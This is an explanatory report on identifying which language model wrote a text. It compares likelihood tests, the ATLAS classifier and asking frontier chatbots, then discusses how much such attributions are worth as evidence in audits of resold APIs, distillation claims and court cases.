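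ATLAS's results only partly match claims about which models learned from which. It attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT, although Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek concerns Claude. The four South Korean models also resembled GPT most, but Ko and colleagues cite no report that any of them had learned from GPT.

Two models can become alike in other ways. A developer can train on public collections of ChatGPT's answers, such as UltraChat, without sending a request to OpenAI. Web pages written by chatbots also end up in training data. Two models may have learned from the same third model, or their developers may have rewarded the same qualities in answers. A classifier given only the finished text can't distinguish between these causes.

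Low rejection rates don't prove that a model was distilled either. The known students had rejection rates of up to 30%, higher than the rate for any of the twelve newer models. Falcon3 and Granite, the examples of models with no reported distillation from the three families, are older and smaller than most of the models they were compared with, so their high rejection rates may reflect age or size. A better comparison would use a large model from 2026 whose developer could document that the model was not trained on another chatbot's answers.

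Resemblance between two models' texts also doesn't show which model learned from the other. In Sun and colleagues' test, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4 when ChatGPT was not one of the options. GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model in that test, came out before Phi-4, so it can't have learned from Phi-4. Phi-4's developers used a large amount of synthetic training data, which makes it more plausible that GPT-4o influenced Phi-4, but that inference depends on release dates and information about training data, which the classifier doesn't use.

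The list of candidates also affects the result. ATLAS could attribute Kimi-K2.6's texts only to GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it attributed 85% of them to Claude. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 had no list of candidates and correctly attributed 77% of K2.6's texts to its developer, Moonshot, although it attributed nearly all the texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. K2.6 could therefore resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own.

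A sudden change between two releases from the same developer is more informative than a single model's resemblance to another developer's model, because many of the developer's habits and data sources probably stayed the same. The share of DeepSeek's texts attributed to GPT rose from 42% for V3.2 to 91% for V4-Pro, while the share of MiniMax's texts attributed to Claude fell from 94% for M2.7 to 44% for M3. The training presumably changed, and new data from another chatbot is one possible cause, but confirming this would require records of that data or of requests to that chatbot.

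## Attribution by likelihood and by asking a frontier model

A trained classifier learns the differences between the candidate models' texts and becomes less accurate when those differences change. Two other approaches are to calculate how probable the text is under each candidate model, and to ask a frontier model, one of the most capable chatbots available, which model wrote the text.

### Average surprise

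Anyone who can see the probabilities a language model assigns to each next word can measure how well a text fits that model. The surprise of a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Expected words have low surprise and unlikely words have high surprise. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. A text's log-perplexity under a model is its average surprise per token:

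log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and wₜ is the token at position t.

Suppose a language has only two words, x and y, and model A writes x with a probability of 0.8 and y with a probability of 0.2. Under A, each x has a surprise of 0.22 nats and each y has 1.61. A's own texts therefore have an average surprise of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50 nats. This is A's entropy. Model B writes x and y equally often, so the average surprise of B's texts under A is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.92 nats. This is the cross-entropy of B's texts under A. In general, if A has word probabilities p and B has word probabilities q,

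entropy H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

cross-entropy H(q, p) = −Σ q(w) ln p(w)

An investigator who knows that either A or B wrote a text can calculate the text's average surprise under A and choose the model whose expected value is closer. The cut-off is 0.71 nats, halfway between the two expected values. A text has this average when 35% of its words are y. The table shows how often this rule would be wrong.

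| Words in the text | A's texts attributed to B | B's texts attributed to A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| 30 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Each additional 20 words reduces the error rates by a factor of three to five. The gap between the two expected values stays at 0.42 nats, but the average varies less by chance as the text gets longer.

The investigator can also move the cut-off to make one error rarer and the other more common. If a 50-word text is attributed to A only when at most 30% of its words are y, the share of B's texts attributed to A falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, but the share of A's texts that the rule misses rises from 0.6% to 3.1%.

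### A test with a guaranteed error rate

The example treats each word as independent of the others, but words in real text depend on one another. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with a model completing a sentence that begins "The sun". The word "also" is an unlikely continuation, but once the model has produced it, "rises" becomes much more likely because of the novel *The Sun Also Rises*. Formulas for independent draws therefore don't apply.

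Their solution is to compare the surprise of each token with the average surprise expected under model A, given the words so far. If A wrote the text, the expected difference is zero at every token, whatever came before. Mathematicians call such quantities martingale differences, and their average stays close to zero in a long text, much as it would for independent draws. Radvand and colleagues used this property to prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, as they do in the table above. They also proved that for some pairs of models, no test could make both errors shrink faster.

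They developed two tests. The first determines which of two known sets of models a text came from, such as the models a company has approved and those it has banned. The second determines whether a text came from one particular model or from an unknown source, which could be a person or another model. In both, the user chooses a tolerance that sets the balance between false attributions and missed ones. The second test is attractive for open-set attribution because it can reject a model without another candidate to attribute the text to.

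The guarantee applies only to sources that are distinguishable from the model in question. Suppose A chose among three words with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Texts from a source that used only the first two, equally often, would have the same average surprise under A as A's own texts, so average surprise alone would not distinguish the two sources.

The investigator has to check whether the text's average surprise under A is close to the value expected for A's own writing, because text from another source can have even lower surprise. In the two-word example, a source that always writes x has an average surprise of 0.22 nats under A, while A's own text averages 0.50.

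This is a problem when the settings are unknown. If A always picked its most probable word, it would write only x, and a test based on an expected 0.50 nats would reject A's own text. An unknown prompt causes a similar problem. "Insulin" is an unlikely word in general but a likely one in an answer about diabetes, so the probabilities are wrong if the investigator leaves out the question. The proven error rates hold only when the calculation uses the same probabilities that produced the text.

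Models from the same family should also be harder to separate, because their probabilities are more alike. If B wrote x with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the gap between the two expected values would shrink from 0.42 to 0.07 nats. With a gap one sixth as large, the investigator would need roughly 36 times as many words for the same reliability, or about 1,800 instead of 50, which is much longer than most chatbot answers.

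The method needs the model's token probabilities but no training texts. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama or Qwen can get these probabilities. According to Radvand and colleagues, OpenAI, Cohere and Google also provide them for some models through their APIs, but Anthropic doesn't for Claude. An investigator can estimate missing probabilities by giving the model the preceding words many times and counting how often each token comes next. With 1,000 samples, the results nearly matched those from exact probabilities in most settings. If every token needs its own 1,000 samples, a 300-token answer would take 300,000.

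### Stand-in models

Earlier methods measured how improbable a text was under other, openly available models, so they didn't need the candidate models' own probabilities. These measurements don't directly give a text's probability under Claude, but Claude's texts may still have a recognisable pattern of probabilities under the open models.

Sniffer (Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how surprising each word is under several models and compares the models' results in pairs. A small neural network then learns which patterns go with which source. GPT-who (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2024) uses only one model but measures how evenly the surprise is spread over the text. Two texts can have the same average surprise even if one is uniformly predictable and the other alternates between stock phrases and unusual words.

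Ko and colleagues rebuilt both methods for MAABench. Sniffer identified the right family for 76% of texts by familiar model versions and 52% of texts by new ones, compared with 59% and 42% for GPT-who. Sniffer may have done better because it had four stand-in models, and two texts that are equally predictable to one model can differ in how predictable they are to another. Neither method measures which words a model prefers, and neither does the statistical ensemble tested on the same benchmark.

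### How ATLAS works

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, replaces the fixed stand-ins with a separate imitation of each family. It adapts one copy of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to GPT's texts, another to Claude's, and so on. Each copy is adapted to predict its family's texts, so a text by Claude should have the lowest surprise under the Claude copy.

The adaptations are small because they use LoRA. The weights of the copy for family k are

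W(k) = W + B(k) × S

where W is the original weights, S is a narrow matrix that all the families share, and B(k) is one for family k alone. Each family also has its own list of 3,584 numbers, which the model receives before the text. With five families, training adjusts about 24.8 million numbers, or 0.33% of the model.

For each training text, the software adjusts the numbers of the family that wrote it, along with S, to lower the text's average surprise. The label only determines which adaptation to train, and the training doesn't reward the software for telling families apart.

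To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through all five copies and records the log-probability ℓ(k, t) that copy k gives to each token t. The simplest rule would be to choose the copy with the highest average log-probability, but then a few unusual tokens could decide the result. ATLAS instead compares the copies token by token and limits how much each token can contribute:

r(k, t) = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ max(ℓ(j, t) − ℓ(k, t), 0) ]

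The sum covers every rival family j, and T is a constant. If no rival gives the token a higher probability, every term in the sum is zero and family k scores 1. Otherwise, the score falls towards zero. An equivalent calculation divides k's probability for the token by each rival's, replaces any ratio above 1 with 1, multiplies the ratios together and raises the result to the power 1/T. This replacement, called clipping, prevents a family's score from rising further when it gives one token a much higher probability than its rivals do.

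ATLAS then averages the scores over all tokens and four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), and attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

Suppose a ten-token text has only two candidate families, GPT and Claude. The GPT copy gives nine of the tokens twice the probability that the Claude copy does, but the tenth is a rare name to which the Claude copy gives 10,000 times the probability. The nine ordinary tokens together favour GPT by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, so multiplying all the probabilities would favour Claude by about 20 to 1 because of a single name. The clipped scores favour GPT:

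| T | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.77 |

At T = 1, the rare name lowers GPT's score by almost a full point out of ten, and it can't lower it by more than one point. Larger values of T reduce all the penalties, so small differences count for less and the score still reflects the size of large ones. At T = 8, GPT is ahead by less than 0.01.

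In an experiment on new model versions, clipping raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8%. Giving each family its own matrix B instead of a shared one raised it less, from 76.1% to 78.2%. Neither change made much difference on familiar versions, where accuracy was already close to 100%.

### Why modelling each family may transfer better

A classifier trained only to separate the families can stop learning once it finds a reliable difference. If Claude puts spaces around its dashes in the training texts and the other families don't, the classifier can do well by detecting spaced dashes and may learn little about Claude's other habits. It then fails when a new version of Claude stops spacing its dashes.

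A copy trained to predict Claude's texts has to learn much more, because every word affects the probability it assigns to a text. It learns the habits Claude shares with other model families as well as the distinctive ones. If one habit disappears, the others can still make the text more probable under the Claude copy. Ko and colleagues cite earlier research in which models of this kind relied less on such shortcuts than ordinary classifiers did.

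Their results mostly support this explanation. The fine-tuned encoders were built from a Qwen model of the same size, with adaptations of the same rank, so a larger model can't explain ATLAS's lead. Without clipping, ATLAS still scored 78.2% on new versions, about six points higher than the best encoder. Modelling each family's text therefore seems to account for roughly half of the twelve-point lead, and clipping for most of the rest.

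ATLAS also did far better than other methods on a new type of text in OpenTuringBench. After training on news articles, it identified the right model for 95.7% of essays, compared with 62.2% for the next best method. But its accuracy was only 41.9% on texts by people that the models had revised or continued, because a likelihood method can't detect a model's habits in words that a person chose. Guessing among the seven models would be right 14% of the time.

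ATLAS also needs fewer training texts. With 1,000 texts per family, it reached 80.1% accuracy on new versions in MAABench, while one of the encoders reached 72.8% with 30,000. Replacing its starting model, Qwen2.5, with either of two other open models changed accuracy on new versions by only about one point.

### Asking a frontier model

A frontier model's training data includes a large amount of text by other chatbots, so the model may be able to recognise them without further training. Desai and colleagues tested this in a study dated 1 December 2026. They collected 2,542 texts by 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces, from 25 prompts for each genre. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 870 for news articles and 1,000 for opinion pieces.

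Five chatbots received each text with the same instructions. They had no list of candidates, no examples of each model's writing and no access to the web. They had to name the developer, model family and version as precisely as possible. Before answering, they had to list the features they noticed, quote a passage for each, and say which model each feature suggested and how strongly. They also had to explain which features decided their answer. The table gives the percentage of texts they attributed correctly.

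| Chatbot | Developer: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Developer: other texts | Developer: all texts | Product line | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

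The best three chatbots recognised nearly all the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no more than 35% of those by the other eight developers. Always answering "Google" would have been right for 14.7% of the texts, and DeepSeek did worse than that overall. GPT-6.1 Sol was also weak at identifying the source, although it told human prose from machine prose about as well as the Claude models did. A chatbot can evidently detect machine prose without being able to identify which model wrote it.

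The 98% figures are recall. Precision was much lower, because the chatbots also attributed many texts by other developers' models to the best-known developers. Fable 5.2 attributed all 300 of OpenAI's texts to OpenAI, but also 476 others, so only 39% of its OpenAI attributions were correct. Its attributions to Anthropic were correct 51% of the time, and its attributions to the eight less familiar developers were correct 79% of the time. These percentages depend on the mix of texts, and 21 of the 34 models came from those eight developers.

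Asking a frontier model also works in other languages. The same 34 models wrote opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish, and Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98.2% of the pieces by models from the three best-known developers. By contrast, the classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on English did poorly on Chinese and Persian.

The accuracy of asking is less certain on short texts, because only 29 of the texts by the three best-known developers had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 got all 29 right, but with so few texts, the true accuracy could still be a little below 90%. MAABench's texts are much shorter than most of these, so the 98% doesn't show that asking a frontier model is more accurate than ATLAS.

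### Naming the version

How often a chatbot names the exact version that wrote a text depends on how long that version has been public. Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right for 64% of the texts by the three older models, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. The chatbots usually named an older version from the same developer instead.

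A chatbot's training cutoff can't fully explain this. Fable 5.2's data runs to June 2026, and eight of the 24 models came out before then. A likely reason is that texts by a new model, and descriptions of its style, take time to accumulate on the web. But a developer's style seems to carry over between versions. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's texts to OpenAI and 99% of Gemini 4 Argon's to Google, although both models came out after Opus 5.5.

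Gemini 4 Argon's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it had named the right version. It reported a confidence of at least 0.85 for about 90% of the texts by the three best-known developers, but its overall results imply that it named the right version for at most 19% of these texts. Its accuracy on the developer rose slightly with confidence, from 90% when confidence was between 0.75 and 0.85 to 100% when it was 0.95 or higher.

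### Recognising relatives

An earlier study, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to identify the model it is talking to. According to Desai and colleagues' summary, models reliably recognised partners from their own family and prominent models from other families, such as GPT and Claude.

The best chatbots in the 2026 study were no better at recognising their own developer's texts than other developers' texts. Fable 5.2 attributed 99.3% of Claude's texts to Anthropic, but it named the right developer for every text by OpenAI and Google. Argon recognised 94.7% of Google's texts, a smaller share than for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never attributed a DeepSeek model's text to DeepSeek. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did best on its own developer's texts, and it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% of all texts.

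The two studies are not directly comparable, because a conversation also reveals how the other model reasons and what it refuses to do. But in both, models recognised well-known model families best. Desai and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen more text by popular chatbots, which is more common on the web. They also point out that distillation could produce the same pattern by making less familiar models write like the popular ones.

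### The reasons chatbots give

The three best chatbots described each developer's style similarly. They noted that GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends its texts quietly. Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, and invents named sources and quotations in news articles. They also cited GPT's curly quotation marks and omission of the comma before "and" in a list, Claude's spaces around dashes, and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

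An investigator can check such reasons against the text, but not an encoder's score. Some of the evidence is easily lost, though, because a word processor can convert every quotation mark to the same style. A chatbot's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer, and a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek gave explanations in the same format, but they mostly ascribed general traits to GPT and Claude that they also found in other developers' texts.

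### Similar style or a familiar name

A chatbot may attribute a text by Kimi to Claude because Kimi writes like Claude, or because the chatbot defaults to a familiar name. To find out which, Desai and colleagues used Burrows's Delta to compare the models' average use of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and layout.

By this measure, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own developer, for all three types of text. Among models from other developers, the more a model's style resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more of its texts the chatbots misattributed to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (where 1 would be a perfect match). MiniMax M2.5 was closest to a Claude model, and the chatbots mostly attributed its texts to Claude. The later M3 was closest to a GPT model on news and opinion pieces, and the chatbots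 nearly always attributed its texts to GPT.

With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 away from the nearest model, almost as close as two random halves of a single model's texts, which were about 0.2 apart. Earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. The comparison with halves of one model's texts makes the newest models look slightly more alike than they are, because the halves contain fewer texts and cover different subjects, which increases the distance between them.

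A general trend towards dense, compact prose explains only part of this. When the researchers removed the effect of six measures of density, such as strings of three or more nouns, from every feature, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to Claude. The shifts towards Claude between releases kept a median of 60% of their size, and the shifts towards GPT were essentially unchanged.

Desai and colleagues conclude that most of the errors reflect similar style, but their results suggest that the chatbots' familiarity with the models matters too. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, while Opus 5.5 managed only 51% and Argon only 17%. All three read the same texts, so the two weaker chatbots failed to use evidence that was sufficient to identify the developer. When the chatbots attributed open models' texts to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits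 for most of those texts, except the ones by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A chatbot may therefore fall back on a familiar name when it doesn't know the model that wrote the text well enough, and choose that name by style.

### What each approach requires

The three methods suit different situations, mainly because they need different things.

| | Likelihood test | ATLAS | Asking a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
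| Labelled texts | None | About 1,000 or more per family | None |
| Candidate's own probabilities | Yes, exact or estimated | No | No |
| Candidate list | One model, or two known sets | Fixed list of families | None |
| To cover a new family | Get access to its model | Collect texts and retrain | Wait for a chatbot that knows it |

The likelihood test is the natural choice for a company checking whether its own model wrote a text, because the company has the exact probabilities and may also have a record of the prompts and settings. An outsider trying to identify Claude's texts would have to estimate the probabilities through a huge number of requests.

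ATLAS works for closed models because it needs only their texts. Ko and colleagues trained it on four high-end graphics processors. Each new text has to go through a seven-billion-parameter model once per family. The main continuing expense is probably collecting texts from new versions of the models.

Asking a chatbot takes no preparation, and the cost depends on the chatbot. For the related task of telling human from machine text, Desai and colleagues list costs per 1,000 texts of about $195 for Fable 5.2, $55 for Opus 5.5 and $11 for Argon. Those texts averaged about 750 words, so attributing a longer text could cost more, but a single attribution by the most expensive of the three should still cost well under a dollar.

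## What an attribution of one text is worth as evidence

The probability that the verdict "Claude wrote this text" is right depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how common Claude's texts are among those the classifier might receive.

Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of Claude's texts and wrongly attributes 1% of other texts to Claude. The table shows the result for 10,000 texts when Claude wrote 2% of them and when it wrote 30%.

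| | Claude wrote 2% | Claude wrote 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's texts attributed to Claude | 196 of 200 | 2,940 of 3,000 |
| Other texts attributed to Claude | 98 of 9,800 | 70 of 7,000 |
| Attributions to Claude that are right | 67% | 98% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, yet with a 2% share a third of its attributions to Claude are wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single text:

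odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if Claude wrote the text, divided by its probability if Claude didn't. Here it is 0.98 / 0.01, or 98. With a 2% share, the verdict raises the odds that Claude wrote the text from 1:49 to 2:1. With a 30% share, it raises them from 3:7 to 42:1.

According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which concerns human authors, the forensic expert estimates the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury sets the prior odds from the other evidence. A browser history full of visits to Claude would raise the prior odds but leave the likelihood ratio at 98.

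### Unlisted models and unknown shares of use

The false attribution rate of 1% holds only for the mix of sources in the test. Suppose that, of 10,000 texts, Claude wrote 30%, the other sources in the test wrote 60%, and GLM-5.2, which is not on the candidate list, wrote the remaining 10%. When ATLAS had to choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini, it attributed 85% of GLM-5.2's texts to Claude. A classifier that did the same here would make 850 more false attributions, and only 76% of its attributions to Claude would be right. Its false attribution rate would rise from 1% to 13%, and its likelihood ratio would drop from 98 to 7.5.

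The next table shows how likely an attribution to Claude is to be right for different shares of texts by Claude.

| Claude's share of the texts | False attribution rate 1% | False attribution rate 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 10% | 92% | 46% |
| 30% | 98% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% | 88% |

An investigator rarely knows which row applies. A chatbot's share of all users is a poor guide to its share among the students on one course or the members of one fraud ring. Asking people doesn't help much, since many don't admit to using a chatbot. Radvand and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,177 submitted manuscripts in which 36% of the abstracts contained some AI-generated text, while only 9% of the papers disclosed any use of AI. The investigator may therefore need to give a range of probabilities.

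### Texts with more than one author

The calculation assumes that Claude wrote either all of the text or none of it. If a student drafted an essay and Claude rewrote half of it, neither is true. Classifiers, including ATLAS, also do badly on texts that people partly wrote.

Attributing each sentence separately is difficult because a sentence contains very little evidence. Mikros describes a study of texts that people wrote with a chatbot's help, in which sentence-level detectors did poorly when segments were short, when the person and the chatbot alternated often, or when the person had edited the chatbot's sentences. Mikros recommends that experts estimate how much a model contributed, with a margin of error, and cites a benchmark that also covers whether the model was the main author, an editor or a paraphraser. That benchmark measures AI involvement in general. Ko and colleagues leave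 to future work the harder task of identifying which model contributed which part.

If a second model has revised a text, a classifier may well attribute the text to the reviser, as BERT mostly did in the paraphrasing tests. The investigator has to decide whether to look for the original source or the reviser before choosing training texts, because the classifier learns to identify whichever one is used to label them.

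### Several texts from one source

A classifier error caused by the source's style is likely to recur in every text from that source, so five texts from the same account don't strengthen the evidence from one text as much as they would if the classifier's errors were independent.

Suppose one source wrote all five texts and the classifier attributes each of them to Claude. If the source isn't Claude, suppose there is a 99% chance that it has the usual false attribution rate of 1%, and a 1% chance that it is an unlisted model with a rate of 85%. For a single text, the likelihood ratio is

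0.98 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.85) ≈ 53

Treating the five verdicts as independent would mean multiplying 53 by itself five times, for a ratio of over 400 million. The correct figure is

0.98⁵ / (0.99 × 0.01⁵ + 0.01 × 0.85⁵) ≈ 204

The first text multiplies the odds by 53, and the other four together multiply them by less than four. Those four nearly rule out an ordinary error, but they do little to rule out the possibility that an unlisted model wrote the texts. Agreement between two methods can mislead in the same way. ATLAS and the best chatbots in Desai and colleagues' study both attributed most texts by MiniMax's M2 models to Claude.

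Repetition within a text also exaggerates the evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) examines LambdaG, a method for human authors. LambdaG compares each word's probability under a model of the suspect's grammar with its probability under models of other people's grammar, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A total of 4 should mean that the text is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect wrote it. Many totals were between 50 and 100, far higher than a few pages of text could justify. On a standard measure that penalises confident errors, the uncorrected totals scored worse than a method that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

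Barlow and colleagues suspect that the method counts a repeated habit as new evidence each time it appears. One of their corrections divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens, so a total of 60 for a 400-token text becomes 3, which corresponds to a ratio of 1,000. Another multiplies the total by the share of tokens that occur only once. Across 15 collections of texts, this second correction did better than the usual calibration, which needs extra training data, in about 45% of tests.

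Counting each repetition in full also helps impersonators. Barlow and colleagues describe how Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing, used semicolons even more often than she did. Someone who wanted to pass a text off as ChatGPT's could similarly overuse a well-known ChatGPT phrase.

### Checking which model a paid service runs

Auditors of paid services can choose their questions and ask as many as they like, which gives them an advantage over someone with a single text. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They then used LLMmap to test eight models on each of three services. LLMmap is a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

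In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the model the service advertised. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same check on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a substitute. At that rate, 24 services running the advertised model would produce about one false alarm, so chance can't explain 11 mismatches.

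The results are less reliable for identifying which model a service used. Two of the 11 matches were with a larger, more expensive model than the one on sale (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. It seems more likely that LLMmap confused models from the same family. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet the services' "GPT-5" scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a hard maths exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the real model on standard tests, but the services may have used a model missing from LLMmap's list, which would explain the result at least as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

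A correct match doesn't guarantee good service. Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services matched the real model but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

Some model substitutions leave almost no trace in the style of the text. For example, a provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) trained four kinds of encoder to tell four models from their quantised copies. Accuracy in every test was between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also point out that a provider can recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the real model.

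Providers can also use a substitute model for only some replies. Suppose a test flags 95% of the substitute's replies and 3% of the genuine model's. If one reply in ten comes from the substitute, the test will flag about 12% of all replies instead of 3%. An auditor can detect that difference over hundreds of replies but not from one. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers choose their own temperature, system prompt and other settings, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with one reference setup may mistake those choices for a substitution, so a fair test has to allow for them.

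### Tracing campaigns and supporting claims of distillation

Someone investigating a disinformation campaign or a fraud usually has the texts but not the account that generated them. The model's developer may have records of that account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and scams that the company disrupted on its service between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. An attribution could tell an outside investigator which developer to contact. Even if one attribution in three is wrong, a mistake only wastes an enquiry. But if the culprits ran an open model on their own computers, no developer has records to provide, even when the attribution is correct.

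Developers' public claims of unauthorised distillation also rest largely on records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It cites IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from industry partners, but not the writing style of the three companies' models. In MiniMax's case it couldn't have, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later accusation, which also gives counts of fake accounts (25,000) and exchanges (nearly 29 million).

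A resemblance in style is weak evidence of distillation, though it could add some support when the records are incomplete. A lack of resemblance is also weak evidence against distillation, because training on exchanges about coding and the use of software tools might barely change how a model writes an essay. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek and 13 million by MiniMax, and MiniMax's were mostly of this kind.

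### Measuring which models people use

A classifier that is unreliable on single texts can still give a good estimate for a large collection, because its average errors are predictable. The correction is

true share = (attributed share − false attribution rate) / (recall − false attribution rate)

In the first example, the classifier attributed 2.94% of the texts to Claude, and a third of those attributions were wrong. The formula still gives the true share, (2.94 − 1) / (98 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%.

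The estimate depends on knowing the false attribution rate. If an analyst thought that rate was 2% when it was actually 1%, the estimate would drop to about 1%, half the true figure. For a model that wrote 30% of the texts, the same mistake would lower the estimate only to 29%. Therefore, this approach suits popular models much better than rare ones.

A voter who recognises an anonymous model can also distort a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, by favouring that model regardless of how good its answer is.

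### A lead or proof

The case for treating attribution as proof is that courts don't require certainty. They accept DNA evidence in the form of likelihood ratios and decide many civil cases on what is more likely than not. An attribution that is right two times in three would meet that standard, and an attribution to a model with a 30% prior share would exceed it easily. Comparison texts are also easier to get for a model than for a person. Barlow and colleagues note that experts need sample texts that match the conditions of the case, and that these can be rare for something like a threatening letter. An expert can ask a chatbot for thousands, as long as the right version is still available.

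The main objection is that nobody knows the error rates for the disputed text. An expert can measure them for unedited answers from familiar versions of listed models, but the text may come from an unlisted model or have been revised by a second one. An average error rate can also hide large differences between writers. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which detectors mistook 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers for AI writing. An attribution system with "human" on its candidate list could make the same mistake and name a model the writer never used.

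Forensic linguists therefore ask for more than a high benchmark score. According to Barlow and colleagues, a likelihood ratio is valid evidence only if tests show it is well calibrated, and the expert has to justify the choice of calibration data to opposing experts. Most attribution scores don't meet this requirement as they stand. ATLAS's averaged scores, for example, rank the candidates but aren't likelihood ratios.

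Mikros explains that US federal judges consider whether a method is testable, whether other researchers have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. For attributing a text to a model, Mikros recommends specifying the model's version and using benchmarks that researchers keep up to date. Software can do the initial screening, with a human expert responsible for the final assessment.

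Courts and universities have already faced a similar problem with AI detectors. Radvand and colleagues report that a New York court annulled a finding of academic misconduct against a student whose work Turnitin's AI detector had scored at 100%. The university had failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a proper hearing. Vanderbilt, Pittsburgh and Johns Hopkins universities have switched off the detector. The New York case concerned whether AI wrote the work, and Anthropic's accusations rested on account records, so in neither did a court or company rely on style to name the model behind a text.

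An attribution used as a lead only needs to be right often enough to justify the next step, such as asking a developer for records or a student for drafts. An expert who presents it as evidence should word it carefully. With the error rates in the first example, the expert could say that the verdict is 98 times as probable if Claude wrote the text as if one of the other tested sources did. It would be a mistake to say there is a 98% chance that Claude wrote it, because that chance also depends on the prior odds.
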